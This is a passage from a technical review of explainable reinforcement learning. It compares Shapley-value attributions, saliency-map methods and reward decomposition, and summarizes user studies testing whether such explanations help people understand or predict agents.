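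Beechey and colleagues argue that a network's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted, and that trained networks tend to use every feature a little anyway. Other researchers hold that a feature the model doesn't use should get no credit. The conditional method measures how well a feature predicts the action, so it can divide credit completely and fairly and still give some to a feature the agent never used. The marginal method measures how the policy's output depends on the feature. To find out what decided the action, an operator needs the marginal method, and has to check that the policy behaves sensibly on the invented states.

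### Behaviour, outcome or prediction

The analyst also has to choose which number the features are dividing. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three: the probability of the action (behaviour), the reward the agent actually goes on to collect (outcome), and an estimate of that reward (prediction). For the car, each move costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10. Turning left at the first junction would have led there by an equally long route, while turning right at the second would have taken the car off the map. With the conditional method, the arrow and the distance always share the credit equally, and each gets:

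| Quantity explained | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Reward collected | 0 | +2.5 |
| Predicted reward | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determined which way the car turned, did not affect how well the car did, and lowered the forecast because it showed that the car was still far away. All three rows are correct, but an operator who asks why the car turned right needs the first one.

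Researchers have often used the wrong row. The 2023 paper lists earlier studies that applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, to an agent's value function, an approach that explains predictions. In one of the paper's test grids, moving north is best in every state, so an agent that couldn't see its coordinates would act the same way. The *y*-coordinate still has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the Q-value of moving north from the starting row, because that row is further from the goal. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, every game ends in a draw, so the predicted reward and every square's Shapley value are always zero. But in the outcome game, the opponent's two marks get the most credit, because they show the agent where it has to block.

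The outcome game can be checked by hand in a five-state grid, where the best move is east from state 1 and north from every other state. Each wrong move from state 1 leaves the agent in place and reduces its reward by 1. If the agent knows both coordinates, its reward from state 1 is 6. If it knows neither, it imitates its average behaviour and goes east only one time in seven, so it makes six wrong moves on average and its reward falls to 0. Its reward is 6 if it knows only *x* and 4 if it knows only *y*. The Shapley value of *x* is therefore ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 4) = 4, and that of *y* is ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 2. In state 2, the Shapley value of *y* is −0.17, because an agent that knows only *y* is more likely to go east by mistake.

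Results are harder to guess in larger games. In a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, one opened square received the most credit for both behaviour and outcome. It was the only square whose number made it possible to locate the second mine.

But people can also find a convincing explanation for wrong numbers. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained why a simulated taxi's *y*-coordinate mattered more to its performance than its *x*-coordinate. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two. They attribute the mistake to looking at only some of the coalitions and warn that Shapley values don't reveal an agent's internal reasoning.

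### Estimated values

Sixteen features form 65,536 coalitions, and each needs an average over the state space, so Minesweeper is already close to the limit for exact calculation. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate the coalition values and another to estimate the Shapley values from them. They tested this on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind small enough to calculate the exact values, with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, or a typical error of less than 0.1. Training also stabilized in a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but nobody can calculate the exact values there, and, as Beechey and Şimşek point out, a low training loss shows only that the second network agrees with the first.

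The efficiency axiom can't be used to check these estimates, because the method adjusts them to satisfy it. The networks' raw values don't add up to the required total, so the method divides the shortfall equally among the features. If three features have true values of 0.5, 0 and 0 and the network estimates 0.2, 0 and 0, the correction produces 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. These add up to the correct total, but all three are wrong, and two irrelevant features now receive credit.

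The estimates can also lag behind a learning agent, so they may describe a policy it no longer follows. When the researchers trained the explanation alongside the agent and updated it only once or twice for each policy change, the error rose sharply as the agent improved. With ten or more updates, the error stayed fairly low.

### Objections to Shapley values

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values have mathematical properties people wouldn't expect of an explanation and don't give people what they want from one. It makes an exception for narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. Reward components under a fixed policy seem to be such a setting, since the values there are differences in expected reward.

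Other critics compare Shapley values with logical rules. Suppose a rover turns back if either of two warning lights is on, and now the first is on and the second is off. The first light being on guarantees the decision, and no minimal rule for the decision mentions the second light, so the second light is irrelevant by the logical standard. If each light is on half the time, the rover turns back with probability 0.75 when neither is known. The Shapley values are then 0.375 for the first light and −0.125 for the second, so the irrelevant light gets a nonzero value. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can also get zero, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in boolean functions with any number of variables.

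A defender can reply that −0.125 correctly answers a different question. For an observer who can't see the first light, learning that the second is off makes it less likely that the rover will turn back. But the rover sees both lights, so this coalition never occurs. The dispute is again about the game rather than the axioms. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) similarly suggests that the method misleads partly because it counts sets of features that it should exclude.

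Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues make the most general objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They consider methods that are complete and "linear", meaning that if a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. This differs from Shapley's linearity axiom, but SHAP satisfies both of their conditions. They prove that for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such attributions can't be relied on to beat random guessing about how the score changes when a feature changes.

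To see why, suppose the rover's preference for the bridge depends only on the river's level. The margin is +1 today and −2 on average. Completeness then fixes the attribution at 1 − (−2) = +3, whatever the rest of the function looks like. If the river rose a little, the margin could go up to 1.5 or down to −0.5, and today's attribution would be +3 either way. If today's margin equaled the average, the attribution would be zero however sensitive the rover was to the river. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect.

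Switching to another method with the same axioms is unlikely to help, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying completeness, linearity and a version of nullity tend to produce similar attributions. Their agreement therefore isn't independent evidence that any of them is right.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and an agent's total Q-value is a linear function of its reward components, so adding 1 to the fuel bar of an RDX always adds 1 to the margin. Shapley values can also still be a true account of how today's score differs from the average, but the theorem rules out using them as a forecast. For forecasts, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. An operator who wants to know whether a higher river would change the rover's choice can enter a higher level and compare the two Q-values, which takes two evaluations.

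### The rejected action as the baseline

The 0.2 left over in the rover's contrast came from using an average over other trips as the baseline. Lin and colleagues use the rejected action instead. Their agent, the one from the Tug of War example, combines predictions about its own future into a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a)),

where Q_F is the list of predictions and C is the combining network. They call this an embedded self-prediction model. The score has to pass through the predictions, so the explanation uses quantities that the agent compared. For a version that stores its values in tables, they prove that the policy becomes optimal and the predictions come as close to correct as desired. This requires sufficiently long intervals between updates of the learning targets, and features detailed enough that actions with the same predictions have the same value.

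The weights on the predictions are average slopes of the combining network, computed with a method called integrated gradients. The method measures each feature's effect relative to a baseline, which for images is often a black picture. Here the baseline is the list of predictions for B, so the weighted differences add up to the margin between A and B.

The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) works less well on these weighted differences when predictions matter only in combination. Suppose a chest is worth 1 only if the rover finds the key and reaches the chest. Action A does both but uses 0.3 more fuel than B, which does neither. Along the straight line from B to A, the bars are +0.5 for the key, +0.5 for the chest and −0.3 for fuel, a total of 0.7. Either advantage alone is larger than the disadvantage, so the MSX contains only the key or only the chest. But an action that found the key,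 didn't reach the chest and used as much fuel as A would score 0.3 less than B. When an agent simply adds its reward components, the advantages in an MSX are enough by themselves to outweigh the disadvantages, but 0.5 > 0.3 doesn't mean that here.

Shapley values with B as the baseline would also give the key and the chest 1/2 each. If the score depended on the squared key prediction times the chest prediction, integrated gradients would give them 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley values would stay at 1/2 each. The two methods would then divide the same margin differently, although both sets of values would sum to it.

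## What do saliency maps show about a neural policy?

An agent that plays a video game from the screen may receive 6,400 pixels at each step. These are far too many inputs for exact Shapley values, and a single pixel means little on its own. Researchers usually explain such agents with saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that influence a network's output. The maps work for almost any visual policy, but people often infer more from them than they show.

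### Two ways to make a map

A gradient map shows how sensitive an output is to a small change in each pixel. For pixel x_i and action *a*, the gradient is ∂Q(s, a)/∂x_i. These maps are quick to compute and still used. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) applies them to an agent's value estimate and to the log-probability of its action. It drops the signs, scales the results to between 0 and 1, and marks every pixel whose scaled value is above 0.1.

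Small changes along the gradient seldom produce an image that the game could display. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blurred one small region at a time. For a location (i, j), they mix the original frame I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here M is a soft round spot centred on (i, j), with values near 1 in the middle and 0 far away, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The saliency of the location is

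S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²,

where π_u lists the network's raw scores for all the actions. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain, whereas covering it with a grey square would add a new object with edges of its own. They make a second map by measuring the change in the agent's value estimate.

To test the method, they needed agents whose reasons they already knew. They added pixels at the top of each frame that showed an expert's most probable move, and trained agents to predict the expert's policy. Control agents saw random values there instead. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. This is good evidence that blurring can find a region that matters, though it is an easy case because one small region contained the whole answer.

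### Which action is the map about?

The formula from Greydanus and colleagues adds up the changes for all the actions, so it can highlight a region that has no effect on which action wins. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, proposed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to avoid this. It first converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and measures how much the probability of the chosen action â falls when a feature changes:

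Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where P(s, â) = e^Q(s, â) / Σ_a e^Q(s, a).

It then takes a softmax over the other actions alone and calculates D, the divergence between their probabilities after and before the change. The two quantities combine as

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

A feature scores highly only if it supports the chosen action and has little effect on how the other actions compare with each other.

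Suppose the rover now learns its Q-values from a camera image that shows the treasure, a sign giving the length of the detour, and some cracks in the bridge. Blurring the treasure halves its apparent value. Blurring the sign makes the detour seem to cost 2 units of fuel instead of 4, and blurring the cracks halves the estimated chance of a crash to 0.05. An earlier formula by Iyer and colleagues measures only the drop in the chosen action's Q-value. A contrastive map would measure the drop in the margin between the two actions:

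S_AB = [Q(s, A) − Q(s, B)] − [Q(s′, A) − Q(s′, B)].

| Blurred region | Q(bridge) | Q(detour) | All actions (Greydanus) | Drop in Q(bridge) (Iyer) | SARFA | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 6 | – | – | – | – |
| treasure | 2.5 | 1 | 22.6 | 4.5 | −0.19 | −0.5 |
| sign | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.63 | +2 |
| cracks | 8 | 6 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.35 | −1 |

Only blurring the sign changes the rover's choice. The first two formulas nevertheless rank the treasure highest, and Iyer's gives the sign a score of zero. SARFA ranks the regions in the same order as the margin, because with two actions K is always 1 and Δp depends only on the margin. (Puri and colleagues intend its scores to lie between 0 and 1, which leaves no room for features that count against the chosen action, such as the cracks.)

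With more actions, SARFA can hide the answer to a contrastive question. Suppose a ferry offers a third route, worth only 2 because a notice marks it as closed, and blurring the notice raises its score to 9. The notice is why the rover chose the bridge rather than the ferry. But blurring it also changes how the ferry compares with the detour, so K falls to 0.22 and the notice scores 0.32, about half the score of the sign. With K fixed at 1, it would have scored 0.76. Puri and colleagues give a chess example in which removing a black pawn makes another move better without affecting the move played. They call the pawn irrelevant, which is reasonable if the question is what supports the chosen move, but the pawn is the reason the program didn't play the other move.

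An analyst can also make a gradient map contrastive by subtracting the gradients for B from those for A, but must do this before taking absolute values. The resulting map shows only which parts of the image the difference between A and B comes from. A bright patch on the sign doesn't tell the operator whether the network treated the detour as long, dangerous or poor in treasure. The penalty of 10 for a crash doesn't appear in the image, so no map can highlight it.

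### Turning readings into experiments

People tend to supply the reason that a saliency map leaves out. In Pong, the map for one strong agent highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. They may be right, but the map alone isn't enough to confirm it.

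In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen looked at how often researchers test such readings. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, of which 40 proposed an explanation and only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three readings by changing the games, using versions of Atari games in which an experimenter can move every object. The game draws each altered frame as usual, so this avoids unnatural images.

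Saliency maps for an agent playing Breakout highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, and the first interpretation was that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, saliency on the tunnel weakened for shifts in one direction and grew for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

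The second concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers held the score fixed, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and ran 50 samples of each. Every intervention changed the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, but saliency on the score over time stayed close to the original pattern. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

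The last interpretation was that the Amidar agent watched for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.04.

These experiments are stronger evidence against the interpretations drawn from the maps than against the maps themselves. If a network reacts differently to tunnels in different places, an accurate map of it would also change when the tunnel moved. The Amidar agent did depend on the score, as its map suggested, although the map didn't show which changes to the score would lower the agent's performance. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for establishing explanations.

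Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps in this exploratory way. Their maps of a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent showed that it wasn't tracking the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found no penalty for being caught by one. That is probably why the agent ignored them.

### Does the map depend on the network?

A map can also fail at the more basic task of describing the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. If a map stays the same, it can't be describing what the network learned. A second test compared maps from networks trained on the correct labels with maps from networks that had memorized more than 95% of a set of shuffled labels.

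Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed no matter how many layers were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. With integrated gradients, randomizing the layers scrambled the signs of the map's values almost at once, but judging by eye would have missed this because the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random.

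*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's results depend on the images used. In new tasks where each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to doubt a method only on similar data. Even when a method passes, the test shows only that its maps depend on the weights.

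In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the weight test to five methods on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game. Greydanus and colleagues' method depended little on the output layer, which affects the choice most directly. Measuring only the chosen action's score, instead of the scores of all actions, greatly increased this dependence. Replacing the blur with black while keeping the original formula made little difference. The problem was therefore the same as in the rover table, where changes to every action counted.

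Their other test starts with a completely obscured frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. A better map should restore the network's original output sooner, which gives a larger area under the curve. They measured two outputs: the Q-value, and the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the state's overall value. These are some of the results for Pac-Man when the obscured pixels were black:

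| Method | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Covering patches in black | 3.08 | 1.23 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 |

SARFA was best at finding what favoured the chosen action, while black patches were best at finding what made the situation good or bad. None of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the game's score, although the other methods regularly did. The score is more useful for judging how well the game is going than for deciding which way to move.

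The ranking also depended on how the researchers obscured the pixels. When they used random colours instead of black, a random map beat all the methods on advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Changing the perturbation used to make the SARFA maps improved their results on the random-colour test in Pac-Man and Frostbite, but lowered them on the black test to about the level of a random map. The test therefore partly measures whether its perturbation removes information in the same way as the one used to make the map. An analyst has to decide which kind of missing information matters before choosing a method.

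### Recent work on robots and visual policies

Some recent studies use saliency maps to assess the agent instead of testing the maps. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the areas highlighted on agents' maps with the pixels relevant to the task, under distracting changes to the image. Its agent reaches an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.566, against 0.463 for the next best. These scores are informative about the agents if the maps are faithful, but they don't measure faithfulness, because a faithful map of an agent that relies on the background should score badly.

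Researchers have also applied saliency methods to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) mask regions of the image to estimate their causal effect on the predicted action. They report that their maps are more faithful than existing ones, and that the share of attribution falling on irrelevant features predicts how well a policy performs under new conditions. If the second result holds up, the maps could be used to predict performance without relying on an interpretation of the robot's reasoning.

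*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares two ways to measure how internal activations affect a robot's actions. Activation patching replaces the activations with those from another run and measures the result, while attribution patching uses gradients to estimate that result. The estimates closely tracked the measurements in the model GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, where the mismatch was greatest in the early layers. A gradient method validated on one policy therefore may not work on another.

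Most maps also concern one action at a time. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues that explaining a robot's success requires changing its actual inputs and following the effects through later states and actions. Atrey and colleagues similarly altered the score throughout a game. An engineer can use such a test to learn what the robot needed to complete its task, which may differ from what decided a single action.

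### A map for each reward component

Reward decomposition can supply part of what a map lacks. If the agent has a separate Q-value for each component, an analyst can make a contrastive map for each one by putting Q_c in place of Q in the formula for S_AB. The component maps add up to the whole contrastive map, because the Q-values add up. For the rover, the drops in margin divide as follows:

| Blurred region | Fuel | Crashes | Treasure | Total |
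|---|---|---|---|---|
| treasure | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| sign | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| cracks | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

An operator can now see that the sign counted in favour of the bridge because it made the detour seem to need a lot of fuel. The cracks counted against the bridge because a crash carries a penalty of 10 and also loses the treasure.

Each row is complete, but the columns don't add up to the reward difference explanation (RDX). The fuel bar is +3, while the fuel column totals +2. This is because blurring the sign left the detour with an assumed fuel penalty of 2 rather than none, and part of the fuel estimate doesn't come from any of these regions. Component maps show which regions affect each bar of an RDX, but they don't divide the bar exactly among those regions.

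*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* applied GradCAM to individual reward components in the Atari game Gopher, where a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. The map of the Q-value for filling holes highlighted the scoreboard. When the network was also trained to predict the immediate reward, the map of that prediction highlighted parts of the ground and the farmer instead.

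They consider the second map more informative and call the first a causal fallacy, because the reward causes the score to change. But the agent chooses by its Q-values, so if its estimate depends on the scoreboard, a faithful explanation has to include the scoreboard. The reward map may therefore be a worse explanation of why the agent acted, even though it better shows what earns points in the game.

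### Causal state distillation

The same paper goes on to train masks that pick out the parts of the state relevant to each reward component. Training pushes the masks towards three properties:

- Sufficiency: the masked state contains enough information to predict that component's reward or Q-value.
- Sparseness: the mask keeps as little of the state as possible.
- Orthogonality: masks for different components share as little information as possible.

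Training also discourages the network from responding to features the designer declared irrelevant, such as the scoreboard, by altering those features and rewarding the network for keeping its internal representation the same. This can make a better agent, but it can't explain an existing agent that uses the scoreboard.

The two versions, R-Mask and Q-Mask, differ in a way that affects faithfulness. In R-Mask, the masks have to predict rewards, but the agent still chooses its actions from the full state. In Q-Mask, each component's Q-value depends only on its masked state, so whatever a mask hides can't affect that component.

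For R-Mask, the researchers measured how often the agent chose the same action from the masked state as from the full one. The figures below compare R-Mask with a "Lite" version trained without the sparseness and orthogonality terms. A lower density means the masks keep less of the state.

| Game | Version | Same action | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | R-Mask | 84.58% | 0.106 |
| Gopher | R-Mask Lite | 79.92% | 0.488 |
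| Ms. Pac-Man | R-Mask | 65.75% | 0.435 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | R-Mask Lite | 88.16% | 0.932 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the tidier masks lead to a different action about one time in three, so they leave out something the choice depends on. The Lite masks do better partly because they hide almost nothing, and a mask that hid nothing would match the original action every time. The match rate and the amount hidden are therefore useful only when read together.

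Q-Mask avoids this mismatch, but its agents played worse. Its average return in Ms. Pac-Man was 19.75, against 27.86 for R-Mask. It was better at finding the right inputs in a small grid with a monster and a treasure, where the researchers knew the correct masks. Its average error was 0.507, against 1.913 for R-Mask, whose treasure mask wrongly kept some information about the monster. Q-Mask's return in the grid was almost as high as R-Mask's, at 1.97 against 2. The learned masks can therefore be accurate when the state consists of six coordinates, but this doesn't show that they are accurate for Atari images.

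Saliency masks can also be hard to tell apart when reward components depend on each other. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill, and the masks for the ghost and pill rewards often looked alike.

The masks also depend only on the state, so they are the same for every action. In the earlier Gopher example, the RDX traced the agent's preference between two actions to the gopher component. The mask for that component covered the gopher and the farmer under both actions. It showed where the relevant objects were but didn't help explain why the agent preferred one action to the other.

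### An active inference agent with a camera

The terms of expected free energy have the same gap if a neural network forms the agent's beliefs. Suppose an encoder processes the rover's camera image and assigns a 0.1 probability to the bridge being rotten. In the earlier breakdown, the bridge then has 0.325 nats of information gain and a disadvantage of 0.450 in the expected result. Both numbers follow from the 0.1, but neither shows which pixels produced that probability.

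An analyst can make a map for each term, just as for each reward component. Let *b* be the probability that the bridge is rotten. The bridge's advantage over the detour, in nats, is

[−b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)] + 0.405 − 4.50b,

where the terms are information gain, fuel and result. If blurring the cracks lowers *b* from 0.1 to 0.05, the information gain falls by 0.127, the result improves by 0.225, and the bridge's advantage rises by 0.098. The cracks therefore made crossing more informative but less attractive overall.

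The second half of this explanation, from the belief to the choice, is exact. An engineer can test it directly by setting *b* to 0.05 and recalculating, without inventing an image. The first half, from the pixels to the belief, still depends on saliency maps, with the same doubts about blurring, gradients and human readings. Atrey and colleagues write that their framework extends to other vision-based agents in deep reinforcement learning. Their experiments did not include an active inference agent, but an engineer can apply the same test to an encoder that turns a picture into a belief, by changing the bridge itself, taking a new picture and checking whether the belief changes as the map suggests.

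A map of what affects the agent's belief also doesn't show what affects its choice. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the blurring method to measure changes in an inner layer of the network instead of its output. Such a map can highlight regions that have little effect on the action. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) points out that a navigation model may encode the information it needs and still fail to use it when choosing. For the rover, when *b* is near 0.011, a slightly higher chance of rot adds about as much to the information gain as it subtracts from the expected result, so the cracks can change the belief while leaving the preference for the bridge almost unchanged.

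## Do these explanations hold up with real agents and real users?

An explanation can be faithful, complete and contrastive and still not help its reader. Researchers have tested reward bars and saliency maps on people, but with different measures. Some studies test understanding, meaning whether participants can say what an agent is trying to do, while others test whether they can predict its next action. Many also ask how satisfied participants are with the explanation. Good results on one measure often come with poor results on another.

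User studies are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Milani and colleagues that found them in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning.

### Reward bars and understanding

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues ran a laboratory study with 124 people who had no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game where it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game and the score. The other groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars for every action, or both.

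At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded their answers. People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps did significantly better than people who had seen neither (F = 8.37, p = 0.005). By the usual conversion from F, the explanations account for about 12% of the variation in scores. Comparing everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't gives a smaller effect, about 5% of the variation (p = 0.012), and the same comparison for saliency maps gives about 2% (p = 0.086).

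Eight participants with no training in AI noticed from the reward bars that the agent expected penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. Most people who saw the bars didn't mention this fault. It arose because the agent had learned with drSARSA, so its estimates included penalties for the random attacks on friends that it made while exploring.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether people can tell which rewards matter most to an agent. They trained several agents with different reward weights to drive on a highway or play Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, participants judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. Some participants watched short videos, and others saw still images with reward bars. The scenes were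 chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments when the choice of action makes a large difference.

After screening, the researchers had 127 participants for the highway and 159 for Pac-Man. Reward bars improved scores in both (p < 0.02 for the highway and p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars brought no significant overall gain. The bars had a large effect for one driving agent, which earned 8 for speed and 5 for changing lanes. On randomly sampled scenes, participants got 44% of the comparisons right with bars and 18% without. On HIGHLIGHTS scenes, the figures were 55% and 26%.

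Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars unusually well, because the questions were about the reward components that the bars displayed. In Pac-Man, the researchers had decided the correct answers partly by looking at the agents' Q-values, which the bars show. The Pac-Man bars also covered only the chosen action, so they couldn't show why the agent chose it over another.

The agents learned with HRA, so their bars could show which rewards had large weights and still wrongly predict what the agents would collect. The study's questions wouldn't have revealed this error.

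### Adding the outcome of the rejected action

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, made videos that show what each of two actions leads to, which a bar chart doesn't. At a chosen moment, they forced the agent to take its second-best action and then let it follow its usual policy for seven steps. The video shows this outcome beside the outcome of the agent's actual choice, as a visual counterpart of the difference between two Q-values.

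Participants again had to say which reward a driving agent favored. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw the videos, the bars and the two combined. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Correct, study 1 | Satisfaction, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 31% | 5.40 | – | – |
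| Outcome videos | 42% | 4.90 | 40% | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 | 48% | 5.06 |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 5.29 | 63% | 5.04 |

The combination beat the bars alone by 19 percentage points in the first study and 15 in the second (p < 0.001 in both). The videos and the bars did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues say both were better than guessing, but that is true only if there was a third answer, such as the "indifferent" option in the earlier study, because guessing between two answers would score 50%.

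The videos may not have produced the whole gain. According to the paper, the combined display included bars for both the chosen and the rejected action, but the description of the bars shown alone mentions only the chosen one. If the groups did differ in this way, some of the improvement may have come from comparing two sets of bars.

None of the differences in satisfaction were significant, and in the first study the group with the fewest correct answers gave the highest rating. In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination last, although they answered best with it. Some found it confusing, and the order may also have mattered, since participants always saw it after the other two.

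### Predicting the next action

Anderson and colleagues also asked participants to predict each attack before seeing its explanation, to test whether earlier explanations had taught them enough to anticipate a new decision. No group did best throughout, and nobody's predictions improved over the session. In three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. Everyone who had only reward bars wrongly predicted one decision where the agent's own health was the key factor.

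Too much information was part of the problem. At every decision, showing people both maps and bars added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for all the other groups combined. The same group had given the best descriptions of the agent, so describing an agent well doesn't guarantee good predictions.

Saliency maps have a weaker record on prediction. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that maps marking the important objects in Pac-Man were no better than plain screenshots for predicting the agent's behaviour.

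Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, directly tested contrastive explanations by having participants use a decision tree to predict an agent's next move in a maze. A complete tree gave the move for every position. A contrastive tree gave the move only where the agent differed from "Alice", whose simple rule participants had memorized, and elsewhere said that the agent did the same as Alice. The analysis covered 51 people and excluded 36 others who failed the practice questions.

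When both trees were large, participants answered faster with the complete tree than with the contrastive one. The reported t statistic of −4.33 implies a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. (The main text gives p = 0.007, but the t statistic fits the appendix's p = 0.00007.) Participants were also faster with the complete tree when it was the smaller of the two, by about 0.4 standard deviations. When the contrastive tree was smaller, response times barely differed. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of tree.

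This is evidence that a contrastive format isn't always easier to use. But participants had to remember an entire policy as the foil, whereas the foil in a reward difference explanation (RDX) is one action, and the subtraction is already done. The study also asked what the agent would do, not why. Whether people understand an RDX better than two separate sets of bars is still an open question.

Other kinds of explanation have considerably improved people's predictions of what an agent will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. With the paper's own method, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher than with either of two simpler kinds of explanation or with no explanation.

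### Confidence and satisfaction

In the study by Towers and colleagues, 100 participants had to identify the goal of a Pac-Man agent. Researchers had trained one agent to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and ghosts, a third to survive and a fourth to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each participant answered four questions with each of four explanations:

- a video of a similar moment from the agent's training
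- a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps
- a sentence naming the agent's next action
- a saliency map made with SARFA

Random guessing would score 25%.

| Explanation | Correct | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar video | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over time | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

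Participants felt they understood the agent almost as well from the next action as from the video, but their answers after reading the next action were close to guesses. Of the 48 answers in that condition given with the highest confidence, only 20.8% were correct. Participants were second most accurate with the reward chart but rated it lowest for understanding.

Most of the chart's success came from the agent that was trying to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it by the sign. They identified it 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals. The chart splits expected reward by time step, like the breakdown by Ruggeri and colleagues, rather than by named component, so this result doesn't directly measure how well reward components work.

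With SARFA maps, participants' most common answer was wrong for all four goals. They seem to have inferred a goal from the highlighted objects, as researchers had done with the Atari maps that Atrey and colleagues later tested. However, SARFA was designed to explain single actions, not long-term goals.

Counterfactual images produced the opposite result from the next-action sentences. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), game frames altered so that the agent would have chosen a different action helped participants understand agents' strategies, but participants found these explanations unsatisfying. Their better understanding also didn't help them choose the right agent for a given task.

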